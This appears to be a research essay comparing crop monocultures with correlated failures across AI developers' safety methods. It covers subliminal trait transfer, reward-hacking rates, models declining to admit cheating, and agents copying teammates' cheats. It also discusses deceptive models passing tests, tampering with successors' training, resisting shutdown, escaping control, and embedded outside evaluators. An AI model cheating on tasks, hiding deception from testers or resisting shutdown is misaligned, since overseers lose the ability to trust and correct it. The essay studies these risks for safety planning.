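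Later experiments have made the role of descent less clear. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes training two students, one Qwen and one Llama, on the same million lists of numbers generated by a Qwen model with a preference for cats. After training, the Qwen student named cats in 57 to 80 percent of its answers, depending on the settings. The Llama student did so in only a few percent, up from none in 1,000 answers before training. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer in either direction between Qwen and OLMo, another model family.

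But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports transfer between models that started from different weights and saw their training data in a different order. A fondness for bears also passed between models in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, all of which split text into pieces in compatible ways. Other researchers have found that ordinary prose carries traits between model families more easily than numbers do. A shared base model therefore seems to make transfer much stronger, but it doesn't seem strictly necessary.

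The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues found it when they trained models with LoRA, but it disappeared when they retrained all the weights. LoRA saves computation by leaving a model's original weights unchanged and training a small set of added numbers. The effect also depended on the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. In one test, a student mentioned wolves in about 50 percent of its answers with the system prompt used in training and 13 percent with an empty prompt, compared with 9 percent before training. LoRA is popular in commercial services that let customers train models, so the effect could still occur in practice, but Nief and colleagues consider it an unstable way to pass on behaviour.

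T cytoplasm passed intact to the next generation, but a subliminal trait can fade when the prompt changes, reach a model from a different family, or turn into something else. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that student models often pick up the teacher's trait along with related ones. The base model is a closer match for the cytoplasm, because every model built from it starts with the same weights. But later training can change any of those weights, whereas crossing a T-cytoplasm plant with a different father never replaced the cytoplasm.

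These experiments show a way that models could come to share weaknesses, but not that any known safety failure in commercial models spread this way. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues' results can also be explained without it, since their student models could have learned the weaknesses from the visible content of the teachers' answers.

### Large differences in cheating

Some recent results seem to count against the idea that models fail alike. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) cheats to complete a task. The tracker gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

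| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The figures for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). According to the same report, OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least.

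The wide spread in cheating rates is good evidence that similar methods need not make models equally prone to cheat. Google's models alone range from 8.0 to 62.8 percent, so the details of how a company trains a model probably matter a great deal.

But the rates do not show whether the models fail independently, because they leave out which tasks each model cheated on. Suppose half the tasks are easy to do honestly and the other half are tempting to cheat on. A careful model never cheats on the easy tasks and cheats on 2 percent of the tempting ones, or 1 percent overall. A careless model cheats on 20 percent of the easy tasks and all the tempting ones, or 60 percent overall. Although the rates are far apart, the careless model cheats on every task that the careful model cheats on.

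Ghanem gives the general formula for a related case, in which one AI model writes software and another checks it:

P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails) + covariance

The covariance is positive if the two tend to fail on the same tasks. In the example above, multiplying the rates gives 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.6 percent. The models cheat together on 1 percent of tasks, so the covariance is 0.4 percentage points. Ghanem also divides the observed rate of joint failure by the rate expected from independent failures. This ratio would be 1 if the failures were independent, and here it is about 1.7.

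Two models' overall cheating rates only set limits on how often both cheat on the same task. GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash could both cheat on between 0 and 0.8 percent of tasks. If their cheating were independent, the figure would be 0.5 percent. For Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the range is 13.7 to 50.9 percent, and the figure under independence would be 32 percent. Finding the actual figure for either pair would require comparing the models' results task by task.

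Models made by different companies may still fail together. Ghanem points out that two organisations can have separate staff, managers and budgets but license the same model or train on the same public data. Models can also share a failure even if it is milder in some of them. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five leading models in a test by Britain's AI Security Institute cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked.

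Testing models separately can also miss failures that spread from one to another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and more than 20,000 agents, many of which could see their teammates' work. Agents that rarely cheated when alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. When the record showed that the teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 percent of the agents that saw it cheated too. Most agents copied the cheat even when it was labelled as rejected.

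Vaid also connected agents in networks of 256. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. A low cheating rate in a test of single agents may therefore be a poor predictor of how agents behave when many of them work together.

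## Where the comparison between crops and AI holds and where it fails

Computer security experts compared software to uniform crops long before anyone applied the idea to AI safety. They disagreed about how far the comparison held, and many of the same disagreements arise with AI. Other researchers have tested the analogy on algorithms that choose between job applicants and found it weaker there than it first seems.

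### The argument over software monocultures

Two biologists made the comparison in an early 2002 letter to *Emerging Infectious Diseases*, quoted in ADTmag's *Questioning the Monoculture Argument* (2004). They wrote that the popularity of a single operating system had made data easier to share but had also made it easier for harmful programs to spread.

Seven security experts made the argument famous the next year in *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003). They pointed out that Windows made up 94 percent of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002. The worms Nimda and Slammer (programs that copy themselves between computers) had spread fast because nearly all the computers they reached had the same flaws. A spare computer protects its owner against a random breakdown, but not against a worm that exploits a flaw in both machines. Geer and colleagues therefore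 wanted society to use several kinds of system, like farmers who grow more than one crop.

Geer lost his job as chief technology officer of a consulting company after the report came out, according to CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006). In Geer and Aucsmith's *Monoculture* (2003), Dave Aucsmith replied to the report that diversity costs money, and that airlines standardise their fleets even though a design defect could ground every plane. Aucsmith added that living things vary in their defences but share basic chemistry, such as the Krebs cycle, which cells use to get energy, and that computers could likewise run the same system behind different firewalls. The corn blight is a difficult case for this argument because the weakness of T cytoplasm was in the mitochondria, where the Krebs cycle takes place.

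In 2007 the US Air Force was planning to run almost identical software on all its desktop computers, and it asked for advice. Two Cornell computer scientists, Ken Birman and Fred Schneider, held a workshop and wrote up the findings, which appear in Schneider (2008), *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*. They concluded that the effect of uniformity depends on the kind of attack:

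- **Configuration attacks** exploit mistakes in how someone has set up a computer. Uniformity helps, because experts can design one setup carefully and use it everywhere.
- **Technology attacks** exploit flaws in the software itself. Uniformity makes these worse, as in a crop.
- **Trust attacks** use one computer to break into others that trust it. Diversity can make these worse, because an attacker can choose whichever machine is easiest to enter.

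In *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, Birman and Schneider (2009) concluded that the usual warning about software monocultures "oversimplifies and misleads". They advised the Air Force to go ahead, but to add artificial diversity by randomizing the memory layout of each copy of a program. The copies do the same job, but an attack written for one layout usually only crashes the others. Microsoft had already announced something similar for Windows Vista.

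Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote the 2003 report, later accepted some of the criticism. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), he noted that the Storm worm had infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. Computers with the same operating system still differed in their updates, firewalls and antivirus programs. He also thought that one system secured by experts could be safer than two run by people who knew less, and that two operating systems offer far less diversity than a natural population. He still considered monoculture dangerous, but put more weight on protecting the systems people already use.

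### What carries over from hiring

The analogy later spread to algorithms that make decisions about people. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) found that a shared algorithm can do harm even if nothing unexpected happens. In their model, two firms each hire one person in turn from the same applicants. Each firm can rank the applicants itself or use a shared algorithm that is more accurate. If both use the algorithm, the second firm gets the runner-up from a ranking that may be wrong, whereas its own ranking would have given it independent information about the remaining applicants. Under some conditions, each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, yet their combined hires are worse than if both had ranked the applicants themselves.

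AI developers could be in a similar position if the training method that suits each of them best leaves them all with the same weakness. But the harm in the hiring model comes from two firms choosing from one pool of applicants, and safety has no obvious equivalent, because one company's safe AI does not leave less safety for the next company.

Raghavan also wrote the most detailed criticism of the analogy, with Hedden. They give several reasons to think algorithmic monoculture does less harm in hiring than its critics fear. Some of these reasons apply better to AI safety than others.

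If 90 firms each hire a different person from the same 100 applicants, ten applicants end up without a job whether the firms use one algorithm or 90. This reasoning does not apply to AI safety, because the number of failures is not fixed. All the leading models could fail in the same week, or none could. Hedden and Raghavan accept that their conclusion depends on the setting, and they leave medicine and criminal justice to future work.

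**Market forces.** A firm that looks beyond the hiring algorithm it shares with competitors may find good applicants they missed, so firms have a reason to seek independent information. AI developers have a weaker incentive to use different safety methods. The hiring firm benefits as soon as the new employee starts work, but a developer that pays for an unusual safety method may gain nothing unless the common method fails, and much of the harm from a failure falls on other people. The developer is more like the farmer who gives up some yield every year to grow a second hybrid.

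**Combining algorithms.** A shared algorithm can combine the information in many separate ones. In simulations with 1,000 applicants, firms made the best hires when they all used the average of their separate estimates, slightly worse hires when each used its own estimate, and worse still when they shared one ordinary algorithm. This result carries over fairly well to AI safety. Developers could all use the same bundle of safeguards and still have a diversity of methods within each company. The bundle would be safer than any one safeguard if the safeguards failed under different conditions.

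Separate algorithms often make the same mistakes because they learn from overlapping data, so replacing them with one algorithm reduces variety less than it seems to. AI models also make similar mistakes, as the measurements described earlier show. But this means only that today's variety gives little protection, and a shared weakness is just as harmful when it is already common.

Discrimination is easier to find in one algorithm than in the combined effect of many. The same is probably true of flaws in safety methods, because researchers who all study one method will find more of its flaws than they would if they divided their time among five. However, close study is less useful against threats that nobody can yet test, as Hooker's 1963 trial of T cytoplasm showed.

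Hedden and Raghavan think the most compelling objection to monoculture is that it reduces exploration. They illustrate this with slot machines that pay out at unknown rates. Players who always choose the machine with the best record may abandon the best machine after a few unlucky plays. If they share all their results, they abandon it together, whereas separate groups have separate chances of sticking with it. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, given enough time, separate groups are more likely to identify the better of two machines.

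This objection applies strongly to AI safety. If every leading developer relies on human feedback because it has worked best so far, nobody learns how well the alternatives work on a leading model. Corn breeders had the same problem with foreign varieties that hardly anyone had tested. Hedden and Raghavan reply that large online platforms deliberately try less proven options. AI researchers do this too, but mostly with smaller models.

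### Four premises

People who use the crop analogy to argue for more varied AI safety methods rely on four premises:

1. Most developers' safety methods share a serious weakness.
2. Something will eventually trigger it.
3. It is worse for developers to fail together than for the same number of failures to be scattered.
4. More varied methods would make a joint failure less likely.

The corn blight fits all four premises of the analogy, though each is less certain for AI. American corn shared T cytoplasm, and race T of the blight fungus attacked plants that had it. Simultaneous losses across many states were harder to make up than scattered losses would have been, and fields with normal cytoplasm escaped.

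### Whether developers share a weakness

Similar mistakes on exams are evidence of a shared weakness, but *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that judgements about whether models agree too much depend on the baseline and on which models and questions the researchers choose. Suppose two models each get 80 percent of a set of questions right. If all the questions were equally hard and the models' mistakes were independent, both would be wrong on 4 percent of them, so a rate of 8 percent would suggest that they share mistakes. But both would also be wrong on 8 percent by chance (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4) if half the questions were so easy that both models always got them right, and each model independently got 60 percent of the harder half right.

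The choice of baseline hardly matters for estimating the risk, since both models fail on 8 percent of the questions either way, but it matters a great deal for choosing a remedy. Different training might help if the models fail together because they had the same training, but it might not if they do so because some problems are hard for any model.

Researchers also disagree about whether shared training methods lead to shared safety failures. In *homogeneity vs heterogeneity in ai takeoff scenarios*, an online discussion from the time of OpenAI's GPT-3, one participant expected AI systems to use the same algorithms but differ in their fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a task, and thought that whether a system was aligned would depend heavily on this fine-tuning. Another replied that once a system is capable enough, fine-tuning mostly specifies the task and does not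 change whether the system is really trying to do it.

Today's models differ widely in how often they cheat, which favours the first view, at least for cheating. The differences are weaker evidence about deception, which a model might hide from its testers. The premise is therefore plausible, but nobody has found a safety weakness that AI developers share as clearly as American seed companies shared T cytoplasm.

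### Whether something will trigger it

A crop's weakness may go unexploited for decades, until the right pathogen evolves or arrives and the weather suits it. A weakness in AI models may be exploited sooner, because attackers look for weaknesses on purpose. Geer argued in the exchange with Aucsmith that Microsoft's near-monopoly on desktop computers had attracted a near-monopoly of the attacks. Defenders can also search for weaknesses, and a developer can pay people to attack its models before release, whereas a corn breeder in 1965 could not test plants against fungi that had not yet evolved.

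Developers may also trigger a weakness themselves by making models more capable. Dung and Mai rated four of the seven techniques they assessed, including human feedback, as likely to fail if AI becomes extremely capable or improves suddenly. Since the leading companies are trying to build more capable models, this trigger is more predictable than the emergence of a new race of fungus.

The word "eventually" leaves the timing open. If developers replace a method before anything triggers its weakness, the weakness does no harm, just as a new disease can't destroy a hybrid that farmers no longer plant. AI companies replace their models often, but they tend to train the new ones with much the same methods. Replacing models may therefore protect them no better than replacing inbred lines protected corn before 1970.

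### Five developers

Whether joint failure is worse than scattered failure depends on how much harm a single failure does. Suppose each of five developers has a 10 percent chance of a serious safety failure. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one developer fails is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent, and the chance that all five fail is 0.1⁵, or 0.001 percent. If one shared flaw determines whether each developer fails, either all five fail or none does, so both chances are 10 percent.

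Now suppose that a shared flaw strikes all five with a probability of 5 percent, and that each can also fail on its own. To keep each developer's total risk at 10 percent, the separate risk q has to satisfy

(1 − 0.05) × (1 − q) = 0.9

which makes q about 5.3 percent. The chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.95 × (1 − q)⁵, or 27.5 percent. The chance that all five fail is 0.05 + 0.95 × q⁵, which is barely more than 5 percent.

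| | At least one fails | Three or more fail | All five fail | Expected number of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 41% | 0.9% | 0.001% | 0.5 |
| 5% shared flaw, the rest independent | 27.5% | 5.1% | 5% | 0.5 |
| One shared flaw decides everything | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.5 |

Diversity leaves the expected number of failures at 0.5. It makes a total failure much rarer but makes it more likely that somebody fails.

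That exchange is worthwhile if the survivors can make up for the failures. When one region's harvest fails, other regions can supply some of the missing food, so a shortage everywhere is much worse than several local ones. Other companies can make up for some AI failures in the same way. If one company's agents become unreliable, its customers can switch to another company. Suppose each failure causes 1 unit of harm, but the failure of all five causes 100 because customers have no company left to switch to. The expected harm is about 0.5 units with independent failures and 10 with one shared flaw.

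Using different safety methods is a bad trade if any single failure is catastrophic. If one company's model helps someone release a deadly virus, the four safe models do not undo the harm. Suppose each developer has a 10 percent risk of failure, and the harm is 100 whether one developer fails or all five do. The expected harm is then 41 if the failures are independent, but only 10 if all five share one flaw. To reduce the 41 to 10, each developer would have to cut its own risk to about 2 percent.

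The security expert Schneier pointed out that a computer network is roughly as secure as its weakest part, so a diverse network is open to attacks on any of its parts. In the trust attacks that Birman and Schneider describe, one compromised machine likewise gives an attacker a way into the rest.

Within a single company, by contrast, a disaster happens only if all the safeguards fail, as in Dung and Mai's calculation with ten safeguards. For five safeguards, the relevant column in the table is "All five fail", and diversity helps no matter how bad the disaster would be. The case for diversity is therefore stronger for the safeguards around one model than for the methods of competing companies.

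Scattered failures can also warn the developers who have not yet failed. The chance that some but not all of the five fail is 41 percent with independent failures, 22.5 percent in the mixed case and zero with one shared flaw. In the discussion on homogeneity, one participant feared that deceptive AI systems with similar goals would wait for a good opportunity and act against people at the same time, without any earlier, smaller incident. Another doubted that their goals would be so similar, and expected some systems to be deceptive without being good at hiding it.

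A warning helps only if people survive the first failure and act on it. Many pinto growers kept planting susceptible beans after a severe rust epidemic. The participant who feared a simultaneous betrayal also expected many organisations to copy methods that had already shown safety problems.

### Whether diversity would reduce joint failure

The rice trials in Yunnan are strong evidence that a well-chosen mixture protects crops. For AI, the effect depends on how different the methods or models really are. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) includes a calculation for AI monitors whose readings contain random errors. If all the errors have variance σ² and any two have a correlation of r, the variance of the average of N monitors is

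σ² × (r + (1 − r)/N)

As N grows, the second term shrinks towards zero but the first stays the same. With r = 0.5, ten monitors have 55 percent of the variance of one, and a thousand have just over 50 percent. Adding monitors built on the same base model therefore soon helps very little, and only monitors with less correlated errors can bring the variance below 50 percent.

Variety also does little if all the models lack the same information. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, studied how to train several models on one dataset so that they rarely all make the same mistake. Some mistakes come from random choices during training, and retraining on the same data may produce a model that avoids them. Other mistakes arise because the data contain no example of the case. The chance that an example is missing follows the same formula as a seed collector's chance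 of missing a rare gene.

A case that occurs once in a thousand examples will be missing from 37 percent of datasets with 1,000 examples and 0.7 percent of those with 5,000. If a dataset lacks the case, all the models trained on it are likely to get the case wrong, however many the developer trains. Companies that train models on the same public data may share such gaps even if they differ in everything else.

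A more varied set of methods could also include some bad ones. The five-developer calculation keeps each developer's risk at 10 percent, but a company that replaces a well-studied method with an unfamiliar one may raise its own risk. Breeders face the same problem when they cross a good inbred line with an unimproved variety. Diversity would probably make AI developers less likely to fail together, but only if the new methods lack the old weakness and work reasonably well.

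### Less variance and less spread

Diversity helps a crop in two ways. It reduces variance, because a drought or disease that ruins one variety may spare another. This makes extreme years rarer but leaves the average loss unchanged. Diversity also reduces the spread of disease, because spores from a sick plant land on plants they cannot infect. This lowers the average loss and protects the susceptible plants too, as in the Yunnan rice trials.

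In the five-developer calculation, diversity changes only the variance in the number of failures. The standard deviation falls from 1.5 when developers share one flaw to 0.67 when their failures are independent, while the average stays at 0.5. If AI failures can also spread from one model to another, diversity might reduce each developer's own risk below 10 percent, which would strengthen the case for it.

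Reid and colleagues make a similar distinction for groups of AI agents. Agents may fail together because their developers built them alike, or because they influence one another while they work. Only the second resembles an epidemic, and experiments have already shown it, with agents copying a teammate's cheating. When agents influence one another, each one that resists the bad example may shield others, much as a resistant plant shields its neighbors.

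Reused attacks are a less exact match for crop epidemics. Ghanem cites work showing that inputs designed to fool one model also fool others to the extent that the models share structure, and Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found that training models on the outputs of the same teacher model reduces the number of different attacks needed to defeat them all. But a fungus has to spread from plant to plant, whereas an attacker who finds a request that defeats one model can send it directly to every other model with almost no effort. A resistant model therefore does not protect a susceptible one.

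Differences between models may still protect them indirectly, because attackers have limited time and money. Suppose an attack costs $50,000 to develop and earns $20,000 from each company whose model it defeats. It is worth developing if it works on three companies' models but not if it works on only two. If the models differ enough, some attacks stop being profitable, and even the models they would have defeated are safer. This break-even point resembles the threshold below which a plant disease dies out. However, differences between models would not deter an attacker who needs only one success and does not care about profit.

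Copying models also spreads weaknesses, since a flaw in a base model can pass to everything developers build from it. The closest agricultural parallel is infected planting material, such as the banana suckers that carried Panama disease to new plantations. But if several developers' models become deceptive during separate training, nothing has spread between them, and diversity can reduce only the variance.

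### Other likenesses and differences

| | Crops | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden weakness | Corn hybrids from many inbred lines shared T cytoplasm | Models from different companies may depend on similar post-training |
| Limits of testing | Field trials cover only the pathogens present | Tests cover only known attacks and existing capabilities |
| Who pays for diversity | The grower pays, and neighbours share the benefit | The developer pays, and the public shares the benefit |
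| Available variety | Hundreds of varieties for many crops | A few leading developers and training methods |
| Adaptation | Pathogens evolve through mutation and selection | Attackers plan, and models may learn to pass tests |
| Recovery | New seed next season, or decades of infested soil | A quick update for some failures, none for others |
| Substitutes | Ready for corn, costly for Gros Michel, not yet on sale for Cavendish | Mostly untested on leading models |

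Crops and AI are most alike in the first three rows. Both can have a serious weakness that tests miss, and neither farmers nor developers have much private reason to pay for variety. Counting different models would not reveal such a weakness, because different models can share it, just as genetically varied chestnut trees shared a vulnerability to blight.

Crop diseases and AI attackers differ more in how they adapt. A fungus depends on chance mutations, but human attackers can read about a new defence and start work on it the same day. Birman and Schneider expected attackers to turn to technology and trust attacks once the Air Force had blocked the easier configuration attacks. Iowa's oat growers saw a similar pattern more slowly, as each new resistant oat succumbed to a different disease or race of fungus.

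The AI model itself might also adapt to being tested, which crops don't do. A deceptive model could behave well during a test and badly afterwards, whereas a breeder's inspection doesn't make a susceptible corn plant look resistant. A developer could therefore select models that are good at passing safety tests without being safe.

Defenders of software and AI can also respond faster. Seed companies took about twenty months to replace T cytoplasm, while a company that runs a model on its own computers can change it for all its customers at once. Schneier gave quick repairs as one reason large worms do not infect every computer. The crop analogy is therefore too pessimistic about failures that leave time for a repair.

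The comparison is too optimistic about irreversible failures. The corn harvest set a yield record the year after the blight. Banana growers with infested soil had to wait decades or move, but the trade survived. A developer cannot recall a model that outsiders have already downloaded, and nobody can withdraw instructions for a weapon once they have spread. If AI systems escaped human control together, people might not get another chance to try a different method.

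A quick recovery also depends on having a substitute. Dung and Mai recommend keeping some alignment methods in reserve in case conditions change. For example, if AI systems began to resist shutdown, developers could switch to a training method that makes this less likely. One candidate is a proposed design called POST agents.

Some safety methods would be easier to switch to than others. Dung and Mai consider human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong training and representation engineering largely compatible with how companies train models now. Debate and iterated amplification assume that a model acquires its abilities and its alignment in the same process, and a Scientist AI would need a new design. Replacing human feedback with debate, amplification or a Scientist AI would be more like a banana exporter's switch to Cavendish, which required new packing plants, than a seed company's return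 to normal cytoplasm. AI feedback and weak-to-strong training would be easier to adopt, but they would have the same failure modes as human feedback.

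## Applying crop-diversity policy to a portfolio of AI safety methods

A safety portfolio is the set of safety methods that a developer, funder or government supports. Crop policy suggests several ways to manage one, but AI researchers and companies have adopted only some of them. In the table, "inferred" marks an AI counterpart based mainly on the analogy with crops.

| Crop policy | AI counterpart | Status |
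|---|---|---|
| Survey of planted varieties | Register of base models, training data, graders and safety methods | Mostly inferred |
| Watch for new diseases | Outside evaluators working inside AI companies | Begun in autumn 2026 |
| News of diseases shared among breeders | Incident reports shared among developers | Inferred |
| Seed banks | Public money for little-used methods | Proposed |
| Pre-breeding | Adapting those methods to each new generation of models | Inferred |
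| Quick replacement of varieties | Tested fallback and a plan for withdrawing a model | Inferred |
| Mixed planting | Different methods within one system | Begun |
| Mixed planting | Different kinds of AI system across the market | Proposed |

### A register of what models share

The 1972 inquiry could show how few varieties covered American farmland because someone had counted them. An AI register would record which base model each product came from, where its post-training data came from (including other models' outputs), which models graded its answers, and which safety methods its developer used. It would also record how widely each model is used, since a weakness in a rarely used model matters less. Gradient Institute comes close to proposing this. It wants risk assessments to consider where models come from, and warns that systems "notionally built on different AI models can still form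 a monoculture".

A study of AI on farms suggests what to calculate from such a register. *Algorithmic Monoculture in Machine Learning-based Site-Specific Fertilizer Recommendation* (2026) considers models that tell farmers how much fertiliser to apply, where a mistake in a popular model costs many farms at once. If the models' errors are independent, a standard index of market concentration captures the risk:

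H = Σ pᵢ²

Here pᵢ is the share of farms that use model i. If the errors are correlated, the calculation has to include the correlations. In the simplest case, where all the models' errors are equally large, it becomes

V = Σ pᵢ pⱼ rᵢⱼ

where rᵢⱼ is the correlation between the errors of models i and j, and the sum includes each model paired with itself (r = 1). This has the same form as M. W. Adams's index for beans, with correlation in place of genetic distance, so a high value is now the bad sign.

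Suppose four models each have a quarter of the market. H is 0.25, which looks fairly safe. But if the errors of any two models have a correlation of 0.6, V is 0.7, and the four spread the risk only as well as 1.4 independent models would (1/0.7). A register that listed only suppliers would not show this correlation.

The register would therefore need tests of how models behave. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cautions that counting providers or model families may overstate diversity, and recommends checking any measure of similarity against actual failures. One existing measure, PhyloLM, treats each prompt as a gene and the first four characters of a model's reply as a version of that gene, then calculates a genetic distance between models.

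General differences can still be a misleading guide to whether failures will be shared, as they would have been with the American chestnut. The same paper proposes a score for how similar the processes behind two models' answers seem to be. Among groups of models with similar scores, choosing models whose answers differed more in meaning did not reduce shared failures.

A company with good records could fill in a register with little effort, but disclosing the entries would be harder. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists training information among the things the company can't publish, because it is commercially sensitive. American seed companies also kept their acreage figures private. A regulator could address this by keeping the entries confidential and publishing only totals such as V. That would also avoid giving attackers a list of products that the same attack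 might defeat.

A register could be wrong even if developers report honestly, because they may not know how much of their training text came from other models. Different names can also obscure shared ancestry, as they did for the corn lines bred from B37.

### Early warning from outside evaluators

Early warning of a crop disease can come from another country, but early warning of a problem with an AI model may have to come from inside the company building it. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research complains that until recently outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. It says such tests could not have caught a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A model used only inside a company might also tamper with its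 successor's training. And the risk depends on whether the company's monitoring covers everything its models do, which outsiders cannot learn from the model alone.

Evaluators have also had limited freedom to publish. When METR, a nonprofit that tests leading models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the account it published (METR, 2026).

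The terms improved in the autumn. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. METR will publish its risk assessments, and Anthropic can require redactions but cannot veto the assessments. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside OpenAI: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* detail two of these arrangements.

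| Evaluator | Host | Terms | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Employee-like access | Risk assessments |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six people for four months, with agreed limits on access | Whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls |
| Transluce | OpenAI | On site for six weeks | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking |

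Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes OpenAI's pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators but agrees that the pilot is much more restrictive than Altman promised. OpenAI says the pilot meets a different commitment, the White House Accord, under which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz finds this plausible but worries that OpenAI is retreating from Altman's stronger promise.

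Deep access has already produced a useful disagreement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models it had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The review appeared on 5 November, nearly four months after the date it assessed. The Corn Blight Watch of 1971, by comparison, sent people into the fields every two weeks.

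In a companion report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could state their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, so readers can check little of it. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and its report lists what it could and could not discuss, so readers can at least tell it from a complete report. Apollo Research negotiated a similar right at OpenAI.

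Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". That aim is sensible, but the same concern may make incident sharing hard to arrange. An account of how an AI model escaped its safeguards may reveal a lot about how the company trained it, whereas Duvick's breeders could warn one another about a new fungus without explaining how to breed a better hybrid.

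A useful incident report would describe what the model did, which safeguards missed it and whether any other safeguard caught it. Portfolio managers most need to know whether another safeguard caught it, because that shows how far two methods' failures overlap. Companies that published these reports would risk embarrassment, lawsuits and giving attackers ideas, so they might instead report to a trusted body that removed the dangerous details.

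METR now works inside both companies, so it could partly fill this role if its agreements let it use what it learns at one to design tests for the other. But if the same few evaluators run the same tests everywhere, the companies will also share the gaps in those tests. Similarly, if ten more laboratories had repeated Hooker's 1963 trial with the same race of fungus, they too would have missed the danger of T cytoplasm.

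### Keeping unusual methods ready

Dung and Mai argue that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails in unusual ways to a more reliable one that fails when the others do. They doubt that companies will pay for the most distinctive techniques, because a company that accepts lower performance in exchange for safety may fall behind its rivals. They therefore suggest that publicly funded programmes pursue these techniques.

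They think Scientist AI is the more promising of the two most expensive options. The other, iterated amplification, may need a redesign. They leave research on debate mainly to the leading companies, which already have the infrastructure to combine it with ordinary training. This is a reasonable division of work, because the case for public funding is strongest where companies have no commercial reason to spend their own money.

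Dung and Mai add that such programmes would need "substantial resources", and the plan could fail without them. A Scientist AI years behind commercial models would not replace those models in an emergency.

Cheaper methods also go out of date, since a technique that worked on a 2024 model may not work on a far more capable one. The counterpart of pre-breeding would presumably be a standing team that adapts each reserve method to current models, runs it, and publishes how it fails and what it costs. If developers release a new generation every six months and adapting a method takes nine, the reserve is always at least one generation behind. The team would therefore need early access to models, which only the developers can give.

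Funders could also fill the reserve with duplicates. Ten grants for variations on human feedback would look like a varied programme, but the variations would probably share most of their failure modes. Researchers have reasons to propose such variations, since work on a popular method is easier to publish and more likely to lead to a job at an AI company.

### A funder's choice between two grants

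Suppose developers protect a model with two safeguards and harm occurs only if both fail. The chance of that is

P(both fail) = a × c

where a is how often the dominant method fails, and c is how often the other safeguard fails in those same cases. The numbers that follow are invented.

Suppose the dominant method fails 10 percent of the time and a funder can afford one grant. The grant could cut that failure rate to 5 percent. Developers would then use a closely related method as their other safeguard, and it would miss 80 percent of what the dominant method misses. Alternatively, the grant could preserve a distinct method that fails 30 percent of the time.

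| Grant | a | c | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improve the dominant method | 5% | 80% | 4% |
| Keep the distinct method, failures independent | 10% | 30% | 3% |
| Keep the distinct method, some overlap | 10% | 40% | 4% |
| Keep the distinct method, heavy overlap | 10% | 60% | 6% |

The funder should fund the weaker method if it catches more than 60 percent of the failures that the dominant one misses, and otherwise improve the dominant method. Improvement is also the better choice if the grant is unusually productive, but with c still at 80 percent, it would have to bring the dominant method's failure rate below 3.75 percent to beat an independent alternative.

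The 4 percent figure for improvement depends on which failures the grant removes. In 100 cases, the dominant method now fails in ten, and a related method misses eight of those. If the grant fixes five that the related method also misses, both methods fail in three cases. If it fixes the two that the related method catches and three others, both fail in five. Researchers tend to fix the failures they already know about, and they often know about them because another safeguard caught them, so I expect the worse end of that range to be common.

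Overlap also limits how much protection the ten safeguards in Dung and Mai's calculation provide. If one shared flaw can defeat all ten, the chance that they all fail is roughly the chance of that flaw. They are then more reliable than a single technique that fails 1 percent of the time only if the chance of the shared flaw is below 1 percent.

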